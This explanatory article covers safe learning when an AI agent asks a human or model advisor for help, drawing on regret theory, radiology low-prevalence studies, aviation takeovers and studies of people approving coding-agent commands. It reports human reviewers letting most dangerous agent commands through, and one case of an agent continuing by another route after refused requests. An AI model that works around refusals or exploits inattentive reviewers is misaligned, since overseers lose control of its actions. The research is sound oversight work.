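# Safe learning when the advisor is weakest where help is requested

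## What changes when the advisor can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and doing more of what worked. This works well in games and simulators, where losing a round does little harm, but badly in surgery or driving, where some mistakes are irreversible errors, meaning that no later action can undo the harm. One remedy is to let the system ask for help before it acts. The learning system is the *agent*, and the person or model it asks is the *advisor*, whom papers also call a mentor, expert, teacher, demonstrator or labeler.

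In each round, the agent sees a case and either acts on its own or makes a *request*, which the advisor answers. Designs differ in what happens to the answer. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the advisor's action replaces the agent's, and the agent observes the result. Letting the advisor's answer stand as the decision is called *deferral*. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a feature for developers who build on the company's Claude models, lets a cheaper model do the work and decide when to consult a model at least as capable as itself. Under Anthropic's suggested instructions, the cheaper model gives the advice serious weight but may depart from it when direct evidence contradicts it.

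In both designs, the agent asks for help when a case looks unfamiliar, risky or hard, so the advisor doesn't see a random sample of cases. The advisor's performance on these cases can differ greatly from its performance overall, and this difference causes most of the problems with asking for help.

### Why trial and error fails

Suppose an agent faces two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell from its experience which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. If the agent ignores an untried action, it may miss the good one, but trying it risks low reward forever.

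Kosoy makes the difficulty precise with two environments. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 on every step the agent keeps choosing it, but choosing B even once moves the agent to a *trap*, a state from which good outcomes are out of reach, and the reward is 0 forever. In the second, A and B swap roles. If the agent chooses A on its first step with probability *p*, its expected loss over *T* steps is at least (1 − *p*)*T* in the first environment and at least *pT* in the second. Whatever *p* is, the larger of these is at least *T*/2. A smarter agent can't avoid this loss, because any action that would reveal which environment it is in leads to the trap in one of the two.

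The quantity in that calculation is *regret*, which is how much worse the agent does than a stated benchmark. If regret grows in proportion to *T*, the average loss per step never shrinks and the agent has not learned anything useful. Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, while Plaut and colleagues compare it with the advisor. An agent can have almost no regret by the second measure and still do badly if the advisor would have done badly too.

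Most learning theory assumes the Heaven or Hell problem away. Some researchers assume that the agent can always recover, others that someone resets it to the start at regular intervals. A less obvious way is to score the agent only on how well it does from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell then counts as a success, since every action there is equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms that score well on this measure across broad enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they meet.

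Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a harsher result. An agent that is guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment has to keep trying everything, so with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer be destroyed. The proof assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, which seems a safe assumption for most environments.

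Training in a simulator postpones the problem, because simulators leave things out and a general enough agent will eventually meet something new. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nobody in real life has to learn purely by trial and error, because people can ask for help. Their examples include a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle.

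One request for help solves Heaven or Hell if the advisor knows the right action. If the advisor names the right action with probability *q* in the state where the agent asks, and the agent follows the advice, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*T*. With *q* at 0.7, about 30 in 100 agents end up in Hell permanently. The advisor's accuracy in ordinary states doesn't affect this loss.

### Why an advisor may be weak where the agent asks

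Advisors can give wrong answers even to simple questions. On January 12, 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives no cause for the worker's mistake. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus incidents of this sort, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*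 (2026).

A slip like that could happen on any case. Four other causes make errors more common in the cases where the learner asks for help, and they need different fixes.

Some cases are ambiguous for anyone. For example, a shadow on a scan may fit an old scar and an early tumor equally well. The agent and the radiologist are both right to be unsure, because the image doesn't contain the information that would settle the matter. Another scan might help, but a better radiologist won't help much.

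Other cases have a clear answer that people could learn with practice, but the cases are too rare for anyone to have had that practice. An agent that asks for help with unfamiliar inputs will ask about such cases by design. For instance, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues asks for help when the current state is too far from the relevant states it has asked about before. An experienced human advisor may have seen an input many times even if it is new to the agent. But if the agent and advisor have learned from much the same events, a case that is unfamiliar to one will often be unfamiliar to the other.

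An agent and its advisor can also share blind spots, and the evidence for this is fairly strong when the advisor is an AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random picking would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the larger one, where it would give about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. Replacing the advisor with a more accurate one may therefore not remove the shared blind spots.

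These percentages describe which wrong answer two models give when both err, not how often both err. They still matter when an agent asks for help, because disagreement with the advisor is a sign that at least one of them is wrong, and that sign is missing when both make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures shared error more directly, using forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose because the human range comes from earlier work on other crowds.

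Polling more models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests majority voting among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. These results also cover only questions that somebody asked, and an agent that shares the advisor's blind spot and is confident in its error makes no request.

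Lastly, the situation that prompts the request can disable the advisor. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and took out traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, a spike in requests created a backlog, and late responses added to the congestion. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Each question may well have been easy to answer, but the system failed because many cars met the same rare event at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars.

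The theoretical counterpart is a *corrupt state*, in which the advisor's answers or the reward signal no longer carry information. Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* allows for states where both fail together. *New paper* (2019), a summary by MIRI, which published Kosoy's work, attributes corruption to tampering with the reward or advice channel. A simpler failure can occur in Anthropic's tool when the advisor model is overloaded or times out. The working model then receives an error message and continues without advice.

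### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 10,000 decisions and asks its advisor for help on 500 of them. On those 500, the agent alone would be right 60% of the time, and the advisor is right 70% of the time. The advisor scored 94% on a random sample of all cases, which overstates how reliable it is when the agent asks for help.

| Who decides the 500 requested cases | Accuracy on them | Errors |
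|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 60% | 200 |
| The advisor, if its 94% average held there | 94% | 30 |
| The advisor as it really performs there | 70% | 150 |

Asking removes 50 errors. The 94% figure suggested 170. Each error removed therefore costs ten requests, where the designer had budgeted for about three.

The 94% figure is correct. It means 600 errors over all 10,000 cases, with 150 on the 500 requested cases and 450 on the other 9,500, where the advisor is right a little over 95% of the time. But requested cases are only a twentieth of the total, so they have little effect on the average. An average of 94% is compatible with *any* accuracy on the 500, down to zero, since the advisor could get all 500 wrong and make 100 errors on the rest. A tester who draws 200 cases at random should expect about ten requested cases, which is too few to notice.

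Counting errors also treats all errors as equally serious. If one in fifty wrong answers on these cases is irreversible, the agent alone would make four irreversible errors and the advisor would make three, while the designer who trusted the average expected fewer than one.

### Three questions for the designer

Anyone who builds or judges such a system has to determine whether the advisor is better than the agent on these cases, whether the designer can know that in advance, and what happens if neither the advisor nor the agent is good enough.

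Deferring reduces errors only if the advisor is more accurate than the agent on the requested cases, where the agent in the example is right 60% of the time. An advisor at 55% would leave 225 errors, 25 more than if the agent had never asked. Even a more accurate advisor introduces some errors. If the two parties' errors in the example are independent, deferral corrects 140 of the agent's errors and spoils 90 decisions that the agent would have got right, for the same net gain of 50. Deferral also spoiled a correct decision in the Austin case, since the car had already stopped. A rule that chooses between the two answers case by case can therefore do better than always deferring.

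It is hard to know the advisor's accuracy beforehand, because the usual numbers measure how well the whole system performs. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that on a web-research benchmark, the small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the larger Opus as its advisor. This is good evidence that the arrangement as a whole works on those tasks, but it doesn't show how often the advice was right when Haiku asked for it, or what would happen on a different mix of tasks. And where errors are irreversible, a designer can't deploy the system and wait for enough mistakes to estimate how often the advisor is wrong.

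When the agent and the advisor are both wrong, no rule for choosing between their answers can help. The example contains 60 such cases if their errors are independent, and 150 if the advisor errs only on cases that the agent also gets wrong. In the second situation, even a perfect chooser does no better than plain deferral. The remaining option is *abstention*, which means taking neither answer and instead stopping, waiting or using a *safe default*, an action known to do little harm whatever the true situation is. Koopman told Fortune that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. In San Francisco the stopped cars blocked traffic, and Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of them stuck in the streets during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, which is also abstention but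 keeps the cars out of the way.

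## How well human experts handle rare and dangerous cases

The best evidence on how people handle rare and dangerous cases comes from visual search, where someone looks through an image for a target, such as a tumor in a mammogram or a knife in an X-rayed bag. The searcher can *miss* a target or raise a *false alarm* when there is none. How often people miss targets depends heavily on *prevalence*, the share of images that contain a target.

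### Misses rise as targets become rare

In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, as Kunar reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). Psychologists call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the *low-prevalence effect*.

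Detection can fall much further when items appear less than 1% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of Airport Scanner, a phone game about searching luggage, found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Professionals may do better, because nothing is at stake in a phone game.

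Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary workload of 14 hospital radiologists. The images carried fictitious names, and each went to one radiologist. They raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

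The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, but the difference was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the cancers missed in the clinic were visible, at least to a reader who expected to see cancer.

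Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues answer that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would tend to produce the opposite result. A better-controlled comparison would be hard to design, because a real screening service can't have 50% prevalence and a laboratory study at 1% would need thousands of readings. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that low prevalence might account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening. He says similar effects occur in specialists who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners.

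Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect is probably somewhat inflated.

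The one good counterexample is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), in which ten radiologists searched lung scans for three kinds of lesion. Cancers appeared in 2% of the scans and harmless air pockets in 40%, yet the radiologists missed 1.5% of the cancers and 4.3% of the air pockets. The radiologists knew which lesions mattered, but the design may also have helped them. Half the scans contained some lesion, so they had no reason to expect an empty image, and the experimenters had made the lesions easy to see. The study suggests that a rare danger is easier to catch when it appears among other things worth finding.

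### Why people miss rare targets

People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching too early. After many images without a target, they look at less of each one before moving on. Eye-tracking studies that Kunar reviews found that people more often never look at the target when targets are rare.

People also demand more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, separates *sensitivity*, how well someone can tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, how much evidence they require before saying "target". A stricter criterion means more misses and fewer false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion was much stricter at low prevalence, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but found no reliable change in sensitivity.

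Some strictness about reporting rare targets is sensible. Let *p* be the prevalence, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. To minimize expected harm, a searcher should report a target when the evidence is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M* times as likely with a target present as without one. At a prevalence of 1% and equal harms, this threshold is 99. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1, and the searcher should report a target whenever the evidence is more likely with one present than without. Habitual strictness that works well when errors do little harm is therefore dangerous when a miss is irreversible.

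A change of criterion only partly explains the mammography results. If the radiologists had only become strict enough to raise misses from 12% to 30%, the standard form of the theory predicts about 10% false alarms in the clinic, but Evans and colleagues found 20%. The difference may be chance, since there were only 50 normal images, but it could also arise if radiologists ended their searches early, which would add misses without reducing false alarms.

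A third proposed cause is motor error, in which people get used to pressing "absent" and do so even when they have seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response, which would have been an easy fix. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that later experiments did not replicate this finding.

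### Remedies and their price in false alarms

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Wolfe's group tried forcing people to respond more slowly, letting two people search together, and adding common targets, but none of these increased detection of the rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that using an eye tracker to show searchers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at also failed. Evidence on having two people read each image is mixed. Kunar's group found fewer misses with two readers, but a second reader doubles the labor.

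In Wolfe's laboratory, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, led people to find more targets even after the burst ended, but also to raise more false alarms. Airport screeners who had just searched a set of bags with many weapons also stayed better at finding weapons once these became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Peltier and Becker report that falsely telling people they had missed targets also raised both detections and false alarms. This deception would be hard to keep up with an advisor who can check whether the feedback is true.

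Becker and colleagues improved detection without the extra false alarms. They scattered 50 *probes*, images with a known target, among 250 ordinary images and told searchers after each probe that a target had been there. In one of their later experiments, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68% to 76%. But when people searched for two kinds of target and the probes contained only one, detection of the other kind didn't improve. This is a serious limitation, because designers can only make probes for dangers they have already thought of.

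Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes the low-prevalence effect larger, presumably because nearly all of it confirms that nothing was there. With feedback on probes, the searcher learns that a target was present. An agent that reports after every request that everything went fine may be training its advisor to miss the rare dangerous case.

A computer can also mark suspicious areas for the searcher. In Kunar's earlier experiments, correct marks helped, but people missed many more targets when the computer marked the wrong place or nothing. In the 2022 experiments, people missed fewer targets, without raising more false alarms, when they searched the image first and saw the marks afterwards. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them on only 34% of trials. An agent with its own suspicions should probably let the advisor look before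 sharing them.

### How the asking policy changes the advisor

An agent that chooses when to ask for help also affects how often its advisor sees dangerous cases. If it asks about everything, the advisor sees them at their natural rate, like a radiologist in a screening program. If it asks only about suspicious cases, the advisor is more like a radiologist who sees referred patients, among whom cancer is much more common.

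Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 decisions in the running example are dangerous. The table below uses the laboratory miss rates as rough estimates of how often the advisor would miss a dangerous case. The rate is 30% when the advisor sees all 10,000 cases and 16% when the advisor sees 500 cases, nearly a tenth of them dangerous.

| What the agent asks about | Dangerous cases sent | Prevalence for the advisor | Dangerous cases caught | Dangerous cases that slip through |
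|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50 | 0.5% | 35 | 15 |
| 500 cases, well chosen | 45 | 9% | 38 | 12 |
| 500 cases, badly chosen | 35 | 7% | 29 | 21 |

Selective asking takes a twentieth of the advisor's time, and it catches more dangerous cases if the agent sends at least 42 of the 50. Below that, the advisor's greater alertness doesn't make up for the cases the agent doesn't send. The exact threshold depends on laboratory volunteers' miss rates, so a designer would need to measure it for the real advisor.

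When targets are common, people begin to report them where there are none. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label images, found individual false alarm rates above 50% in one condition where 90% of images contained the target, and individual miss rates above 50% in one where 10% did. Combining the labels of several people increased these errors in both conditions. If three independent labelers each miss a target 55% of the time, a majority vote misses it about 57% of the time.

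Each particular danger may also remain rare even when the learner asks selectively. If a tenth of requests are dangerous, split evenly among a hundred causes, the advisor sees any one cause about once in a thousand requests. Stephen Mitroff, who studied the Airport Scanner data, makes the same point about medicine, where cancer may be present in 1% of cases while a particular sign of it is far rarer.

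### People who approve what software agents do

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, so ordinary users act as the advisor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

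Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers. But even if people with more at stake blocked several times the testers' 13.6%, they could still let most dangerous commands through.

People did better when harmful requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these. The share ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport to confirm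 a flight.

The low-prevalence effect predicts the difference from Anthropic's result, but the two studies differ in almost everything else. Yan's own comparison supports the prediction less. In another group, a model filtered out eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. Prevalence rose from 39% to 70%, yet people approved 46% of the overstepping actions, slightly more than before. Visual searchers miss the target, whereas these people had a plain description of the action and judged it acceptable. Some may have wanted the call to the airport. Selective asking can't correct a mistaken judgment about what the agent should be allowed to do.

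A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved 67% of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

Requests often lack the information a person needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued in a different way. The practitioner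 couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

More effort doesn't necessarily make a reviewer better at finding defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks even though their success at finding defects varied a lot, so an agent couldn't have used their confidence to decide when to trust them.

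Human review helps in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages built to trick people into unwanted choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent than when they did the task themselves, mostly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. However, they noticed less of the rest of the page. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual requests. People seem to engage more with questions that call for their judgment than with repeated routine requests.

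### Taking over without warning

Experts are sometimes asked to take over a situation that is already going wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators the rest, which tend to be the difficult ones, while operators lose the practice those tasks require. Operators also need time to get a feel for the current state of a process. Bainbridge observed that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but an emergency doesn't allow that time. She concluded that the most reliable automation, which needs human help least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

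Airline pilots are among the most heavily trained operators. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 of them on stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. When these events came in the form familiar from training, the pilots responded correctly and much alike. When the same events came unexpectedly, without the cues the pilots had learned to act on, the responses were less appropriate and varied widely.

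The crash of Air France Flight 447 is the best-known case of experts mishandling a rare emergency. In June 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then put the plane into a stall and never recognized it. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

A follow-up by Casner and colleagues, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), qualifies Bainbridge's argument. The sixteen airline pilots in the study had mostly kept their hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills, even though they rarely practiced them. They had more trouble with the thinking parts of the job, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. An agent with an unfamiliar problem would be asking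 its advisor for these thinking skills.

Drivers have far less training and usually far less time. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading, but the slowest driver took almost 26 seconds. People respond faster in emergencies, though not always better. Gold and colleagues, in *Take Over!* (2013), found that drivers with five seconds' warning decided more quickly than those with seven but generally drove worse.

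People supervising an automated system may fail to step in even when they see the danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a car on a test track that drove almost perfectly until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Of 76 drivers, 21 saw the obstacle but still crashed into it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. An advisor can come to expect the same of an agent that rarely needs help.

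### When expert judgment deserves trust

Experts sometimes make excellent quick decisions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters decide under pressure, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Firefighters often meet both conditions, and people who pick stocks generally don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, and that people can be skilled at one part of a job but not at a neighboring part, without knowing where their skill ends.

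Experts tend to get too little practice with rare cases, even where the cues are regular. They often get no feedback either. Wolfe points out that a patient whose cancer goes undetected might leave the clinic and never return, so the radiologist may not learn of the error.

Simulators can supply some of the missing practice if they don't always present the same emergency in the same way. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues gave one group of airline pilots unpredictable and varied exercises and another group a predictable set. The pilots with varied training did better in a later surprise test. Unlike Becker's probes, this training carried over to a situation the pilots had not rehearsed.

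Experts also have more to offer than intuition. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines at about 2,800 feet after it struck a flock of geese over New York. The checklist for a double engine failure assumed a much higher altitude, and the crew had no time to finish it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit before the checklist called for it, which kept electrical power available to the flight controls. He judged that he couldn't reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

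The crew had never practiced that landing, but they understood how the aircraft worked and could reason about what it would do. They also knew at once what had gone wrong, unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who had slightly more time. An agent that asks for help can influence how much time its advisor has and how well the advisor understands the problem, by asking while the situation is still safe and explaining what it has observed and why it stopped.

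## Measuring the advisor on the cases the agent sends

A designer has to score an advisor on requests to find out how well it answers them. This takes five steps: fix the rule by which the agent asks, collect cases by applying that rule, obtain reference answers that are better than the advisor's, score the agent and the advisor on the same cases, and repeat when either of them changes. Each step is simple, but a mistake in any of them can produce a plausible but wrong score, often one that overstates how well the advisor does.

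### The procedure and how it fails

The asking rule usually contains a threshold, such as asking whenever the agent's confidence is 62% or lower. A designer who tries many thresholds on one set of cases and reports the best result on that set will overstate the benefit, because the best result is partly luck. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) avoided this by setting their AI's thresholds on one set of mammograms and testing them on others, including 82,851 from two screening sites that were new to the AI. On the first set, they chose a threshold at which the AI, reading alone, found the same share of cancers as the radiologists. At the new sites, the AI found 84.6% of cancers and the radiologists found 87.2%.

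The test cases have to come from the stream of cases the agent will meet in use. A designer can collect them by running the agent without letting it act and recording when it would have asked for help. Cases that experts consider hard are a poor substitute, because the agent may find different cases hard. The advisor should see each case as it would in use, with the same information, wording and time limit. Dangerous cases should be as common in the test as they are in use. If they are more common, the low-prevalence effect means the advisor will miss a smaller share of them and look more alert than it is. If the agent acts step by step, even recorded cases go out of date once it starts to follow advice, because the advice takes it to states it would not otherwise have reached.

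Reference answers should come from a source with more information than the advisor had, such as a biopsy, or from better experts with more time. If the advisor or its close colleagues supply them, the mistakes they share won't be counted. Leibig and colleagues' data include only cancers that the German screening program found, so a cancer that both of its radiologists missed can't count as an error. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, a report by the radiology society RSNA, describes a Dutch study whose mammograms included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 that surfaced between screenings. Leibig and colleagues' definition would have excluded those 34, about 9% of the total, though some of them may not have been visible at screening.

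The same problem arises when a model supplies the reference answers. Kim and colleagues had leading models judge the answers of other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

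The distortion can be large. Suppose the requests are multiple-choice questions, and the advisor answers 70% of them correctly and the reference model 80%. If the advisor fails every question that the reference model fails, and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those, the two agree on 82% of the questions and the advisor appears to be 82% accurate. If instead their errors are independent and each picks at random among three wrong options, they agree on only 58%. A vote among many models doesn't solve this if they choose the same wrong option, as they often did in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*.

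Real outcomes are a better reference, but the agent may see them only when it follows the advice. Suppose a reviewer approves 60 of 100 commands and refuses 40, and 57 of the approved commands do no harm. The reviewer was right in 95% of the cases with a known outcome. Nobody finds out what the refused commands would have done, so the reviewer's accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Screening has the opposite gap. A woman whom the radiologist recalls gets further tests, but a woman sent home gets a definite answer only later, if at all. One remedy is to send a random sample of the unresolved cases to a better source.

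Scoring both parties on the same requests shows whether asking helps on average, but the average can hide groups of cases where asking makes results worse. An advisor that is right on 70% of requests might be right on 90% of one half and 50% of the other, while the agent is right on 60% of each. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that a rule for choosing who decides is optimal only if it separates cases finely enough to pick out those where the human is better. This can be impossible if the human uses information that the system can't observe. For example, two scans may look the same to the system, while a doctor knows that one of the patients has had cancer.

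A designer should also score some cases that the agent did not send to the advisor, because the cases it did send cannot show how often the agent was confident and wrong.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured both the agent and the advisor in unusual detail on the cases where the agent asked for help. They studied 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini model had written in reply to users. The agent was an AI fact-checker, built on a later Gemini model, that searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. It made 50 attempts at each sentence. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict.

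The researchers recruited 475 crowd workers as advisors, choosing them for general competence rather than skill at checking facts. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority decided. Reference answers came from a separate pool of people trained in fact-checking, three for each sentence.

| Sentences | Number | AI alone | Human majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
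| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| AI confidence 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The middle row is calculated from the other two. The AI was right on about 1,682 sentences in all and on 169 of the 280, which leaves 1,513 of the other 1,638. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, the crowd's accuracy was 11 points lower than on the rest, and the AI's was 32 points lower. So the crowd was less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences the AI sent it. Letting the crowd decide those sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, or about 30 fewer errors.

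The paper's appendix gives the crowd's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. If that figure is right, the crowd's accuracy on the confident sentences would be about 87% and its fall would be about 16 points, still only half the AI's fall.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they didn't use a separate set. The gain doesn't depend on the exact value, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. The threshold also worked with new ratings from crowd workers, but that test reused the sentences and the AI's answers, so the gain on new sentences could be smaller. The human scores may also be slightly too high if the same web pages mislead both trained and untrained people.

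The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for three of the ten groups.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
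| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. People who saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the AI was right and much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this *over-reliance*. They also found it when they added the AI's confidence to this display and when they showed the verdict and confidence without the reasoning. With the verdict alone, the harm was too small to distinguish from chance. Paying people for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance.

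Only search results shown with selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Search results alone made almost no difference. Showing people the AI's arguments for and against the sentence avoided over-reliance but gave the lowest overall accuracy, 64.9%, perhaps because people skipped the long text.

In a further round, people who saw the search results and quotations reached 84.5% on the 280 sentences by majority vote, which raised the combined system to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so practice probably explains some of the gain. When the researchers later tested more practiced raters, individuals working alone scored 74.1% on the same sentences, up from 67.3%. The combined system scored 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the quotations. Showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced their individual accuracy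 to 70.0%.

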